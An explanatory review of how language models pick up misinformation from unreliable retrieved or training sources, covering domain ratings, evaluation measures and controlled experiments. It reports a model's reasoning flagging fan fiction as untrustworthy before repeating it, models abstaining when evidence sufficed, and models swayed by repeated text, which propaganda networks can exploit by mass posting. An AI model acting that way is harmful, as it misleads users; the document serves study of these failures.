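# Language models that rely on unreliable sources: the misinformation risk and what evaluations show

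## How language models get facts and what makes a source unreliable

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, and they write the short summaries that search engines now show above their links. The facts in an answer come from the text a developer trained the model on or from pages the system looks up while answering. Some of that text is false. An unreliable source is one whose factual claims are often false or unchecked, whether or not anyone behind it means to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent. Spreading it on purpose is usually called disinformation.

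In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%, though this may partly be because people are noticing them more (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Far fewer people get news from chatbots. In the same survey, 15% did so at least sometimes, up from 9%, and 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% across the countries it polls, up from 7% a year earlier (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

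News is a small part of what people ask about, so these last figures understate the exposure. In the institute's 2025 survey on generative AI, 24% of respondents used AI tools every week to find information and only 6% to get news, according to NewscastStudio's summary, *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025). By June 2026, about half of US adults (49%) used chatbots, according to another Pew survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). By Google's own count, its Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google also counted over 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, its search summaries, in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, though that presumably includes people who scrolled past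 them.

### Training text and retrieved documents

During training, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the actual next token, a word or piece of a word, becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in this expression depends on whether a sentence is true or on who wrote it. A claim that a thousand pages repeat will usually shift the parameters more than a claim on one page, and afterwards the model keeps no list of the pages that did the shifting. Developers can filter the text beforehand, or give more weight to collections that they consider good, but outsiders seldom learn what went in. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts flawed training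 text and this secrecy among the causes of false answers, and adds that errors which AI systems publish now may end up in the training text of later models.

The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. The text a model is given when it answers, including these documents, is called its context. Retrieved material can be newer than the model, and a reader can check it. When a newspaper corrects an article, the next search can pick up the correction, whereas a model trained on the old version keeps the error until somebody retrains it. A model that uses retrieval still draws on its training, however, and a retrieved page may contradict what it learned there. Two retrieved pages may also contradict each other. Researchers call either situation a knowledge conflict.

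### A retrieval system, step by step

Suppose someone asks how many people died in the Tarn Mill fire of 1911, a disaster invented for this example. The county archive has a page with the inquest record, which lists 12 dead. A ghost tour company has a page about the "40 lost souls of Tarn Mill".

The system first turns the question into a search query, so the user's wording affects which pages it finds. A user who asks why the owners covered up the 40 deaths has put the false number into the query, and pages that repeat the number will match it well. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* by putting each claim to the assistants both as a fact-checker would and as a believer looking for confirmation would.

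A search engine then looks through its index for candidate pages. It can only return pages in that index, and when a topic has little reliable material (a data void), most of the candidates will be weak sources.

Next comes ranking. Many systems convert the query and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that stand for meaning, and sort the passages by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

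$$\text{score}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

Here $q$ is the query's vector and $d$ is the passage's. The formula measures relevance. The author, the date and the site's record of accuracy affect the score only if they leave a trace in the passage's wording. Commercial web search engines add other signals, such as how many sites link to a page. These probably help, but links measure popularity more than truth. The ghost-tour page, with the fire and the death toll in its title, could easily outrank a scanned inquest record.

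The system then strips the top pages down to text and places passages from them in the context. Stripping can remove a retraction notice or a banner that marks the site as satire. People use much more than one passage to judge a news site. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Heuer and Glassman (2024) describe 11 widely used criteria, six of which would be hard for a site's owner to fake: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, sources and reputation. Most of these six are hard to judge from three paragraphs and a web address.

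When the model then writes its answer, its instructions usually tell it to rely on the documents, which is sensible when the documents are sound. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that earlier retrieval systems typically drew on small, vetted databases, while an assistant that searches the open web has to vet its sources itself. They invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could have learned the answer in training, and gave each model a single worthless document, such as a piece of fan fiction, among irrelevant pages. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to reply "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available. Every model they tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly always. When asked separately, the same models could correctly identify the better sources.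 The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates may well be lower today, but the result suggests that a model can have the information it needs about a source and still not use it.

Finally, the system attaches citations, which are an imperfect record of the pages it fetched. Vykopal and colleagues cite earlier work that found assistants sometimes fetch many pages but cite few, or answer without fetching any.

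A designer could account for a source's credibility at almost any of these steps. They could drop certain sites from the index, multiply the similarity score by a rating of the site, print that rating beside the passage in the context, or train the model to abstain (decline to answer) when the evidence is too weak. Designers have to add these measures deliberately, because a basic system works without them.

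### Three different failures

The Tarn Mill question can go wrong in three ways, which people often lump together.

- **Faithful repetition.** The search returns only the ghost-tour page. The answer gives 40 deaths and cites that page, which does indeed give 40.
- **Unsupported statement.** The search returns the archive's page. The answer gives 21 deaths and cites the archive, where that number appears nowhere.
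- **Wrong choice.** The search returns both pages. The answer gives 40 deaths, although the inquest record was in the context too.

Faithful repetition is the central problem when models rely on unreliable sources, and it is hard to detect. A common check on cited answers measures groundedness, the share of an answer's statements that its cited sources support, whether or not those sources are right. This check catches the unsupported 21, but it gives a perfect score to faithful repetition, and to the wrong choice as long as the answer cites the ghost tour. Vykopal and colleagues make the same point about methods that treat all retrieved sources as equally reliable, so they score groundedness together with the sources' credibility.

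The failures also need different fixes. One way to prevent the model from choosing the wrong page is to have it compare the two. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, models did much better when a reliable document accompanied the unreliable one. When the model faithfully repeats an unreliable source, it has no second page to compare, so the system has to search again, fall back on what the model learned in training, or decline to answer.

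The word "hallucination" blurs the distinction between making up a claim and copying one from a bad page. It often means that a model has made something up, but Shao also uses it for copied errors, as do Ahdritz and Kleiman.

### Kinds of unreliable source

Ahdritz and Kleiman sort sources by reliability. Encyclopedias and respected newspapers, whose claims go through editorial review, count as trustworthy. Forums, social media and blogs are "potentially trustworthy", and fiction and unattributed tracts are untrustworthy. This scale is workable for a test, but it leaves out why a source contains a falsehood, which matters because the warning signs differ depending on the reason.

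Satire is false on purpose, and its authors expect readers to see the joke. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overviews presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. A rumour is unconfirmed but may turn out to be true. A careful newspaper will report it with a caveat, which can be lost in a one-line summary.

User posts range from expert advice to jokes, often in the same thread, and Google's notorious suggestion to put glue on pizza apparently came from a joke. Models seem to give user posts considerable weight. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that, across model families, models accepted claims in the style of Reddit, a large discussion forum, more often than those in the style of any other weak source they tested.

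Propaganda is harder to spot because it can look like ordinary news and mix true reports with false ones. Some propagandists publish in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve their claims, a practice called LLM grooming. Commercial pages can also be unreliable because their publishers have something to sell. A company's "ten best" list that includes its own product may mislead readers about which product is best, even if it contains no plain falsehood.

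Outdated and retracted work can come from an excellent publisher, so judging the website does little to identify it. A dosage guideline from 2009 may have been correct when a hospital posted it, and copies of a journal article keep circulating after the journal withdraws it. Vykopal and colleagues class research publications as credible, so a retracted paper would presumably count as a good source under their scheme.

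### How domain ratings are made

Nobody can check every page, so researchers mostly rate whole web domains. Two sets of ratings appear often in studies of AI answers.

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists rate news sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, in its version of April 2026, sets these points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
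| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names those in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

An analyst reads the site, drafts a report, contacts the publisher if the site looks likely to fail a criterion, and sends the draft to senior editors. A score below 60 means "unreliable". Satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' posts get a description instead of a score.

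NewsGuard's score measures journalistic practice, which is related to accuracy but is not the same thing, so the weights have some odd consequences. A site that fails only the criterion on false content scores 78, which NewsGuard labels "generally credible". If it also fails on responsible reporting, it scores 60 and still passes, although in practice a site like that would probably lose the points for corrections as well. A site that has never published anything false can fail, with a score of 57.5, if it hides its owner, editors and writers, prints no corrections and blends opinion into news.

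Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent site that rates news outlets, puts more weight on the record of errors. Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, as updated in August 2026, a source's factual score is

$$F = 0.40\,C + 0.25\,S + 0.25\,T + 0.10\,B,$$

where $C$ stands for failed fact checks, $S$ for poor sourcing, $T$ for lack of transparency and $B$ for one-sidedness. Each runs from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. The site's own example has values of 4, 6, 7 and 6, which give 5.45, or "mixed". Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. They count fact checks from the past five years, ignore errors that the outlet has corrected, and may add cases that they document themselves. A separate "credibility" rating also gives points for political balance, web traffic and age, so it matters which of the two a study uses. Media Bias/Fact Check describes its ratings as human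 assessments rather than scientific measurements, and some publishers dispute the scores that raters give them.

Raters broadly agree on which news sites are more reliable than others. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. But raters who rank sites similarly can still disagree about which ones count as unreliable. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.60 classified as unreliable 80% of the domains in a set by professional fact-checkers and 29% of those in a set by the company Ad Fontes Media, partly because the sets contain different sites. Studies therefore have to state their threshold. For example, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*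 calls a domain unreliable if it scores below 60 at NewsGuard, or 7 or more at Media Bias/Fact Check, where higher scores are worse and the "low" band now starts at 6.5.

A domain's rating is also a poor guide to the quality of any particular page. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that domain ratings assume uniform quality within a site, which is rarely if ever the case, and that weak sites often reprint articles from agencies such as the Associated Press. *Yesterday's News* (2024) suggests that publishers of unreliable sites may also mix in good articles to look trustworthy. An answer can therefore be correct even if it cites a low-rated domain, or wrong because it repeats a mistake from a famous newspaper.

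A website's reliability can also change over time. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, had a language model judge articles from 300 domains and then predicted each domain's Media Bias/Fact Check factual rating from those judgments. Accuracy rose from 90% to 95% when they gave recent articles more weight (an article from the newest year counted fully, one from the year before counted half, and so on). They wanted a way to rate new domains, which have no reputation yet. Missing ratings matter for AI answers because assistants cite many kinds of websites, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists only 9,850 active sources. Vykopal and colleagues excluded unrated domains from their credibility rates, so an assistant could take its answer from a seller's new website without affecting the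 score.

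## What evaluation papers measure and which harms they address

Besides using a site's rating, researchers score the answer itself, and their measures can give very different results for the same text.

### One answer, six measures

Suppose an assistant answers the question about the invented Tarn Mill fire with five statements and four citations.

| Statement | True? | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
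|---|---|---|---|
| The mill burned down in 1911. | Yes | County archive | Yes |
| An inquest followed. | Yes | County archive | Yes |
| The fire killed 40 people. | No | Ghost-tour company | Yes |
| The owners rebuilt the mill in 1913. | Yes | Town museum | No |
| The mill spun cotton. | Yes | None | – |

If the ghost-tour site has a low credibility rating, four measures follow directly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{all statements}} = \frac{4}{5}$$

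$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{statements that their cited sources support}}{\text{all statements}} = \frac{3}{5}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{supported citations}}{\text{all citations}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

$$\text{low-credibility share} = \frac{\text{citations to low-credibility domains}}{\text{all citations}} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Groundedness counts the false death toll as a success and the true sentence about cotton as a failure. If the assistant instead gave the correct toll of 12 from its training, without citing a source, accuracy would rise to 5/5 but groundedness would fall to 2/5. A developer who tuned the system for groundedness alone would therefore keep the answer that cites the ghost tour.

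Vykopal and colleagues avoid this by splitting the score into the 2/5 of the answer that credible sources support and the 1/5 that non-credible sources support. But their results still depend on how they treat missing citations and ratings. They check a statement that has no citation against every page the answer cites, so if the archive page happened to mention cotton, overall groundedness would rise to 4/5. Their credibility rates omit unrated domains, so if nobody had rated the ghost-tour company, the low-credibility share would fall from 1/4 to zero. *SourceBench* (2026) scores only the cited pages and leaves the text of the answer to other benchmarks.

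The last two measures describe a batch of answers:

$$\text{false-claim rate} = \frac{\text{answers that repeat a known false claim as true}}{\text{all answers scored}}$$

$$\text{abstention rate} = \frac{\text{answers that decline}}{\text{all answers scored}}$$

If a researcher asked about 100 such disasters, this answer would add one to the numerator of the false-claim rate, no matter how good its other four sentences are.

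Some studies look for any false statement, including ones nobody had in mind beforehand, and then it matters a great deal whether they count statements or answers. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, put 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four models, in the versions available on May 10, 2026, with web search switched on. On average, 4.3% of the claims in an answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were false, but 41.1% of its answers contained at least one false claim. The answers averaged 17 claims each, which gave them many chances to go wrong. If errors struck independently, the share of answers with an error would be

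$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{17} \approx 0.53,$$

so the errors probably bunch together in some answers. The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. xAI's Grok 4.3 did slightly better than Claude per claim (3.6%) and slightly worse per answer (42.9%).

Good sources did not guarantee accurate answers in this test. Claude's cited sources had the highest average quality score, 81.5 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74.3, yet only 8.9% of its answers contained a false claim. Weak sourcing is also hard to notice from the answer alone. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers flagged the sources of some web search answers, but those answers were no worse than the others on fluency, topicality or scope. Only the reviewers' overall judgment of whether an answer was fit to publish partly reflected the weak sourcing.

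### Choices that move the headline rate

A model's overall error rate depends on the mix of questions in the test. If a model repeats a false claim in 2% of its answers to ordinary questions and 30% of its answers to trick questions, its overall rate would be 16% on a test with equal numbers of both and 3.4% on a test with 5% trick questions. About half of the *NewsBench* prompts came from places where people discuss politics online. Experts wrote another quarter, partly to provoke rare failures, and the rest were synthetic, including some adversarial variants. The published rates combine all of these prompts, so the 41.1% figure does not estimate how often Claude got an everyday news question wrong.

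It is not always obvious whether a sample makes a test harder or easier. Vykopal and colleagues took their 100 claims from fact-checking organisations. Propagandists have written about many of these claims, which makes them harder to handle, but fact-checkers have written about them too. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of their chats. A rumour that started the same day would have no fact-check to cite. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests models on artificial websites, made 43% of its sites low in credibility and left out sites of middling credibility because models in pilot runs struggled to tell them apart from the rest. Leaving them out gives a clean test but removes the cases in which a model most needs good judgment.

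Researchers also have to decide which questions to count. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, put 100 questions from a set about common misconceptions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and kept the 74 that it answered correctly without documents. The measure is then

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{kept questions that the model gets wrong with documents}}{\text{kept questions}}.$$

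The override rate was 57% with three false passages in the context and 38% with three passages from Wikipedia, so the false content probably accounts for only about 19 of the 57 percentage points. Without the Wikipedia comparison, the full 57% would have looked like an effect of misinformation.

The two rates also contain different kinds of error. Yigit-Sert marked an answer wrong if it failed to state the correct fact, and separately rated its confidence from 0 (hedged or uncertain) to 2 (assertive). Wrong answers given with the false passages were mostly assertive, averaging 1.6 points higher than those given with the Wikipedia passages. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers with Wikipedia passages averaged at most 0.4, so at least 60% of them were hedged or uncertain.

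Testing a model only on questions it can answer alone isolates the effect of the documents, but it leaves out the questions that people have most reason to look up. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), which tests models that call tools such as web search, therefore defines two measures. The adoption rate covers every case in which the planted content reached the model, and the override rate covers only the items that the model answers correctly without the tool.

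Wording also matters, though the user's wording may matter less than the developer's. When Vykopal and colleagues wrote as someone who believed the claim, 2.7% of GPT-4o's rated citations went to non-credible sites, compared with 1.8% when they wrote as a fact-checker. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be partly noise. Perplexity, a search assistant, barely changed. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found a much larger effect from the instructions that accompany a retrieved passage. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, each with a passage that supported a false answer. When told to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle conflicts with the answer it believed, the model adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time. When told to check the passage's reliability and then either answer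 from it or abstain, the model adopted the false answer 87.0% of the time.

The second instruction sounds safer, but it also tells the model that the passage takes priority. It reduced accuracy with true passages too, from 85.8% to 64.2%, mostly because the model abstained. A single "robustness" figure for o4-mini would therefore be of little use unless the study also printed its prompt.

A system that declines every question has a false-claim rate of zero. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MisleadQA* for reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together, and their results support this. They gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) passages that were true but concerned the wrong year, place or person. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise abstain, roughly halved how often they chose the wrong answer the passage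 suggested, but mainly because they abstained far more often. Accuracy fell even when a correct passage was present.

Whether an abstention counts as a failure depends on the task. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, "I don't know" is correct when the model is given only a worthless document, but counts as an error when it is also given a reliable one. On pairs of real news articles, they report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24% and an abstention rate of 22%, so nearly all of its errors seem to have been abstentions.

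Answers with caveats are harder to score. "A ghost-tour company says 40 people died, but I found no official record" contains the false number but would mislead few readers. Vykopal and colleagues put statements that attribute a claim to someone else in a separate category and exclude them when measuring groundedness, because their grader would otherwise often have treated them as the assistant's own claims. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only when clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. That rule lowers the reported rate of false claims, and marking ambiguous claims false would be about as easy to defend.

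Human graders disagree too. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, the experts' agreement in *NewsBench* was 0.83 for classifying sources by type and 0.39 for judging whether claims were true. Much of the disagreement was about how strictly to read phrases like "most states".

Experts are also too expensive to grade every claim, so most large studies use a model instead. The model grader in *NewsBench* tended to reject claims that experts accepted. False claims are rare, so even a few wrong rejections can inflate the reported rate. If 2 claims in 100 are false and a grader catches both but wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones, it will report almost twice the real rate. Some of the rejections in *NewsBench* were justified, though. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of the disputed claims and found that 60% were either false or open to reasonable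 doubt.

The grader also scored responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and it rated GPT-5.5 by far the most accurate of the four models. That result may well be right, and the grader could look things up on the web, but a grader is less likely to catch a mistake that it would make itself. Lai and Huang had a second model regrade 200 responses, and the two graders agreed on 92%. This shows that the labels are consistent, but two models can make the same mistake.

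### Which harms the measures capture

Many evaluation papers open with a danger to people and then score text. How well the score captures the danger varies a lot.

Vykopal and colleagues chose health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues because false claims about them can hurt people, and they worry that users will trust an answer just because it cites a source. Their measures capture the conditions for that misplaced trust quite well, since they identify answers that rely on bad sources, but they do not measure whether an answer endorses the false claim. An answer that cites a propaganda site to rebut it raises the non-credibility rate as much as one that repeats the site's claims as true.

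Wilde and colleagues are concerned with people who form political beliefs from AI answers. Counting false claims comes closer to measuring that harm, but their scheme gives every false claim the same weight. In one of their examples, an answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. This counts as much as a wrong polling date, which could keep someone from voting.

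Lost trust is the vaguest of the harms. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that misinformation undermines the reliability and trustworthiness of language models. They use multiple-choice questions to measure how often a model picks the false option. This is a reasonable test of reliability, but it can't measure users' trust because no users took part. The introductions to *FutureBench* and *MisleadQA* make a narrower case, presenting conflicting or ill-fitting passages as a technical problem, and the papers' measures fit that problem closely.

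Yigit-Sert argues that a falsehood is more persuasive when stated confidently, and so measures confidence as well as accuracy. This is an improvement, but a rating of how assertive an answer sounds does not show that anyone believed it.

In some settings, a wrong answer is a reasonable proxy for harm. *DRNOISE* (2026) concerns research agents, which search repeatedly and write up a conclusion, in work such as financial analysis and due diligence. According to the paper, users act on the conclusion without rereading every source. Adding misleading evidence lowered the accuracy of four models by 66 to 88 percentage points. If users do behave this way, many of those wrong conclusions would lead to wrong decisions, though accuracy doesn't measure how harmful those decisions would be.

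More often, a model's answers only weakly predict its later actions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that relied on the same facts, their rate of false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 points higher than that of models trained on matching true documents. So a high rate of false claims may overstate the effect on decisions.

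Checking only whether a model repeats a specific false claim can miss related misinformation. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts that inflated the number of people arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped repeating the inflated number but still wrote that people had been arrested for arson. A grader who checked only the number would have passed those answers. *Beyond Belief* (2026) likewise compares how credible a model says a piece of misinformation is with what the model then does in simulated tools.

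None of these designs can show that somebody skipped a vaccine or changed their vote. Researchers would have to follow people to show that, and the papers here study outputs because they are easy to collect and compare.

A benchmark could also do harm if developers train their models to score well on it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measures how far naming a source shifts a model's choice between two conflicting claims. Schuster and colleagues decline to say which sources models should prefer. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people on the margins are sometimes more credible than the official view. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that their credibility ratings may have regional or cultural biases, which a model trained to follow the ratings would pick up.

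### Releasing documents written to mislead

Researchers who test models on false documents usually have to write them, often in large numbers and in a convincing style. If they publish the documents so that others can repeat the test, a search engine may index them or a developer may collect them as training text, and models could then repeat the false claims outside the test.

Peng and colleagues took the most open approach. Their dataset contains over 10 million generated texts. By their breakdown, about 7.8 million of these are false, 18 for each of 431,113 questions, in styles that include news reports and encyclopedia entries. In their ethics statement, they promise a public-domain licence and describe the data as solely for scientific research, though that description does little to stop an automated crawler from collecting it. They also explain how they filtered out offensive content,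 but they do not discuss what might happen if the false texts spread.

Vykopal and colleagues had less new material to release because they used claims that were already circulating. They accept that publishing their method could help people who want to manipulate assistants, but judge that transparency is worth the risk. That seems right for claims that fact-checkers have already publicly debunked. However, the appendix lists the claims by topic, including the false claim that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA, without labelling which are true and which are false. Labels would be easy to add and would make the list safer.

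Using invented subjects makes test documents less dangerous. Ahdritz and Kleiman published their documents, but a leaked page about an invented agency could hardly lead anyone to a wrong decision about a real one. A leak would mostly spoil the test, because later models might recognise the material, but the researchers can generate a new set. Invented subjects can also make the test less realistic, and some models suspected that the information was fictional.

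Studies can test models on real topics without releasing misleading documents to the public. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) placed 5,933 such documents in isolated retrieval pools, where only the agents being tested could find them. The researchers also checked each false conclusion by hand against authoritative sources. Without this check, a model could be marked wrong for accepting a claim that was true.

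*Beyond Belief* restricts release the most. Its test materials that call for an action use fictional scenarios, placeholder identifiers and links that do not work. The protocol, scoring rubric and analysis code are to be public, but researchers must request the test materials. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check, which is a real drawback for a benchmark, but the restriction is probably justified when a document is designed to make a model act.

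## Controlled experiments with conflicting or unreliable documents

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what a model reads, change one thing at a time, and check whether its answer changes. Knowing how much the answer should change helps in judging the results.

### What a careful reader would do

Suppose that one of the two death tolls for the Tarn Mill fire, 12 or 40, must be right, and that a reader has no prior reason to favour either. Each source $i$ is right with probability $r_i$, and the sources make their mistakes independently. Bayes' rule then gives

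$$\ln\frac{P(12)}{P(40)} = \sum_{\text{sources for } 12} \ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{sources for } 40} \ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when both tolls are equally likely. A source that is right 95% of the time contributes ln 19 = 2.94. One that is right 60% of the time contributes only ln 1.5 = 0.41, and one that does no better than a coin contributes nothing. If the county archive is the 95% source and ghost-tour sites are 60% sources, the reader should conclude the following:

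| Sources for 40, against the archive's 12 | Their total log-odds | Chance that 12 is right |
|---|---|---|
| One ghost-tour site | 0.41 | 93% |
| Seven independent sites | 2.84 | 53% |
| Eight independent sites | 3.24 | 43% |
| Eight copies of one site | 0.41 | 93% |

So eight independent weak sources outweigh the archive, but eight copies of one weak source count once, because copying adds no new observation.

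The model's prior knowledge adds another term to the sum. If its memory is right 90% of the time, that term is the log-odds, ln 9 = 2.20, which should outweigh a single ghost-tour site but not the archive. It is therefore a mistake for a model to always follow its documents or to never follow them.

In practice, nobody knows a website's $r$ exactly, and most questions have more than two possible answers. If two sites independently give the same unusual number, that is stronger evidence than the formula suggests, because they could have given so many other wrong numbers. This makes it even more important to tell copies from independent reports. A designer could build weights like these into the retrieval step, but the experiments below mostly leave the weighing to the model.

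### Obviously bad sources: the SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman built the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test) around the easiest case, in which a model only has to ignore an obviously worthless source. For the main question set, they had GPT-4o write documents about 200 invented agencies, 200 crimes and 200 disasters in seven styles: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, and rambling tracts with no named author. Each document came with a web address or a label such as "unknown".

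The test has three tasks, each with a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first, described earlier, the model sees a single worthless document and should abstain. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should give the number from the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a fact the other lacks, and should leave out the fact from the unreliable one.

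These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if there was one, was Britannica:

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that such models do much better on all three tasks. The figures support this for contradictions, but on the other two tasks Gemini accounts for most of the advantage. When given only a worthless document, o3 copied from it as often as GPT-4o did, and o3's summaries were worse than GPT-4o's. Even Gemini's lowest error rate on the first task, with 4chan as the source, was 37%.

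Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 clearly beat the 4-billion version in only one category of contradiction, and the 70-billion version of Meta's Llama 3 did, if anything, worse than the 8-billion version.

When the models used unreliable material, their explanations show that they had often recognized the problem. While planning one summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. A few steps later, its draft mentioned that the agency might run grants for local projects, an idea found only in the story. The finished summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", a fictional program from the story.

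To check whether model-written documents had skewed the results, Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. One article in each pair came from Reuters and the other from a site that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, for example about the colour of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with 20% on the model-written documents, and Llama 3.3's was 43%, compared with 32%. The error rates were probably higher because two news articles look more alike than an encyclopedia entry and a 4chan post.

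When asked to explain one of its abstentions on these pairs, Gemini answered that Reuters was the more trustworthy source, but that it couldn't determine whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink because the documents conflicted. This is too cautious by the calculation above, in which a reader who trusts one source at 95% and the other at 60% should be 93% sure. But a site that prints false political stories has little reason to lie about a shirt. The two sources may be closer in reliability on that kind of fact than their reputations suggest, so the correct answer is less clear than the scoring implies.

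### Who said it and how often

Schuster and colleagues ran a finer comparison than fan fiction against Britannica, testing whether models favour some kinds of source when nothing else differs. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The tables in each pair describe the same entity but disagree on one attribute, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person, and tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

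Models often have a slight preference for one answer before they see any source, perhaps because it comes first. The measure therefore subtracts that preference:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}).$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a 55% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the model's source preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers average this difference over all pairs, with the tables in both orders.

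Every model preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Within a type, they preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Allowing the models to reply that the question "can't be answered" changed little. Most models rarely gave that reply, although it would have been reasonable because the two tables were equally plausible and their sources were invented.

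This ranking is a sensible default, but it is fragile. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media in three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

Printing the text twice was enough to make all the models favor social media, while naming a second user without repeating the text had little effect. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, treating the first and third cases alike because both have two users, and ignoring the duplicate in the second. If deployed chatbots behave the same way, a propaganda network can gain influence just by posting one story on many sites. Instructing the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition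 helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues then tried to train the habit out of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy of it as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(T(U) \,\|\, S(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(T(U) \,\|\, S(R)\big),$$

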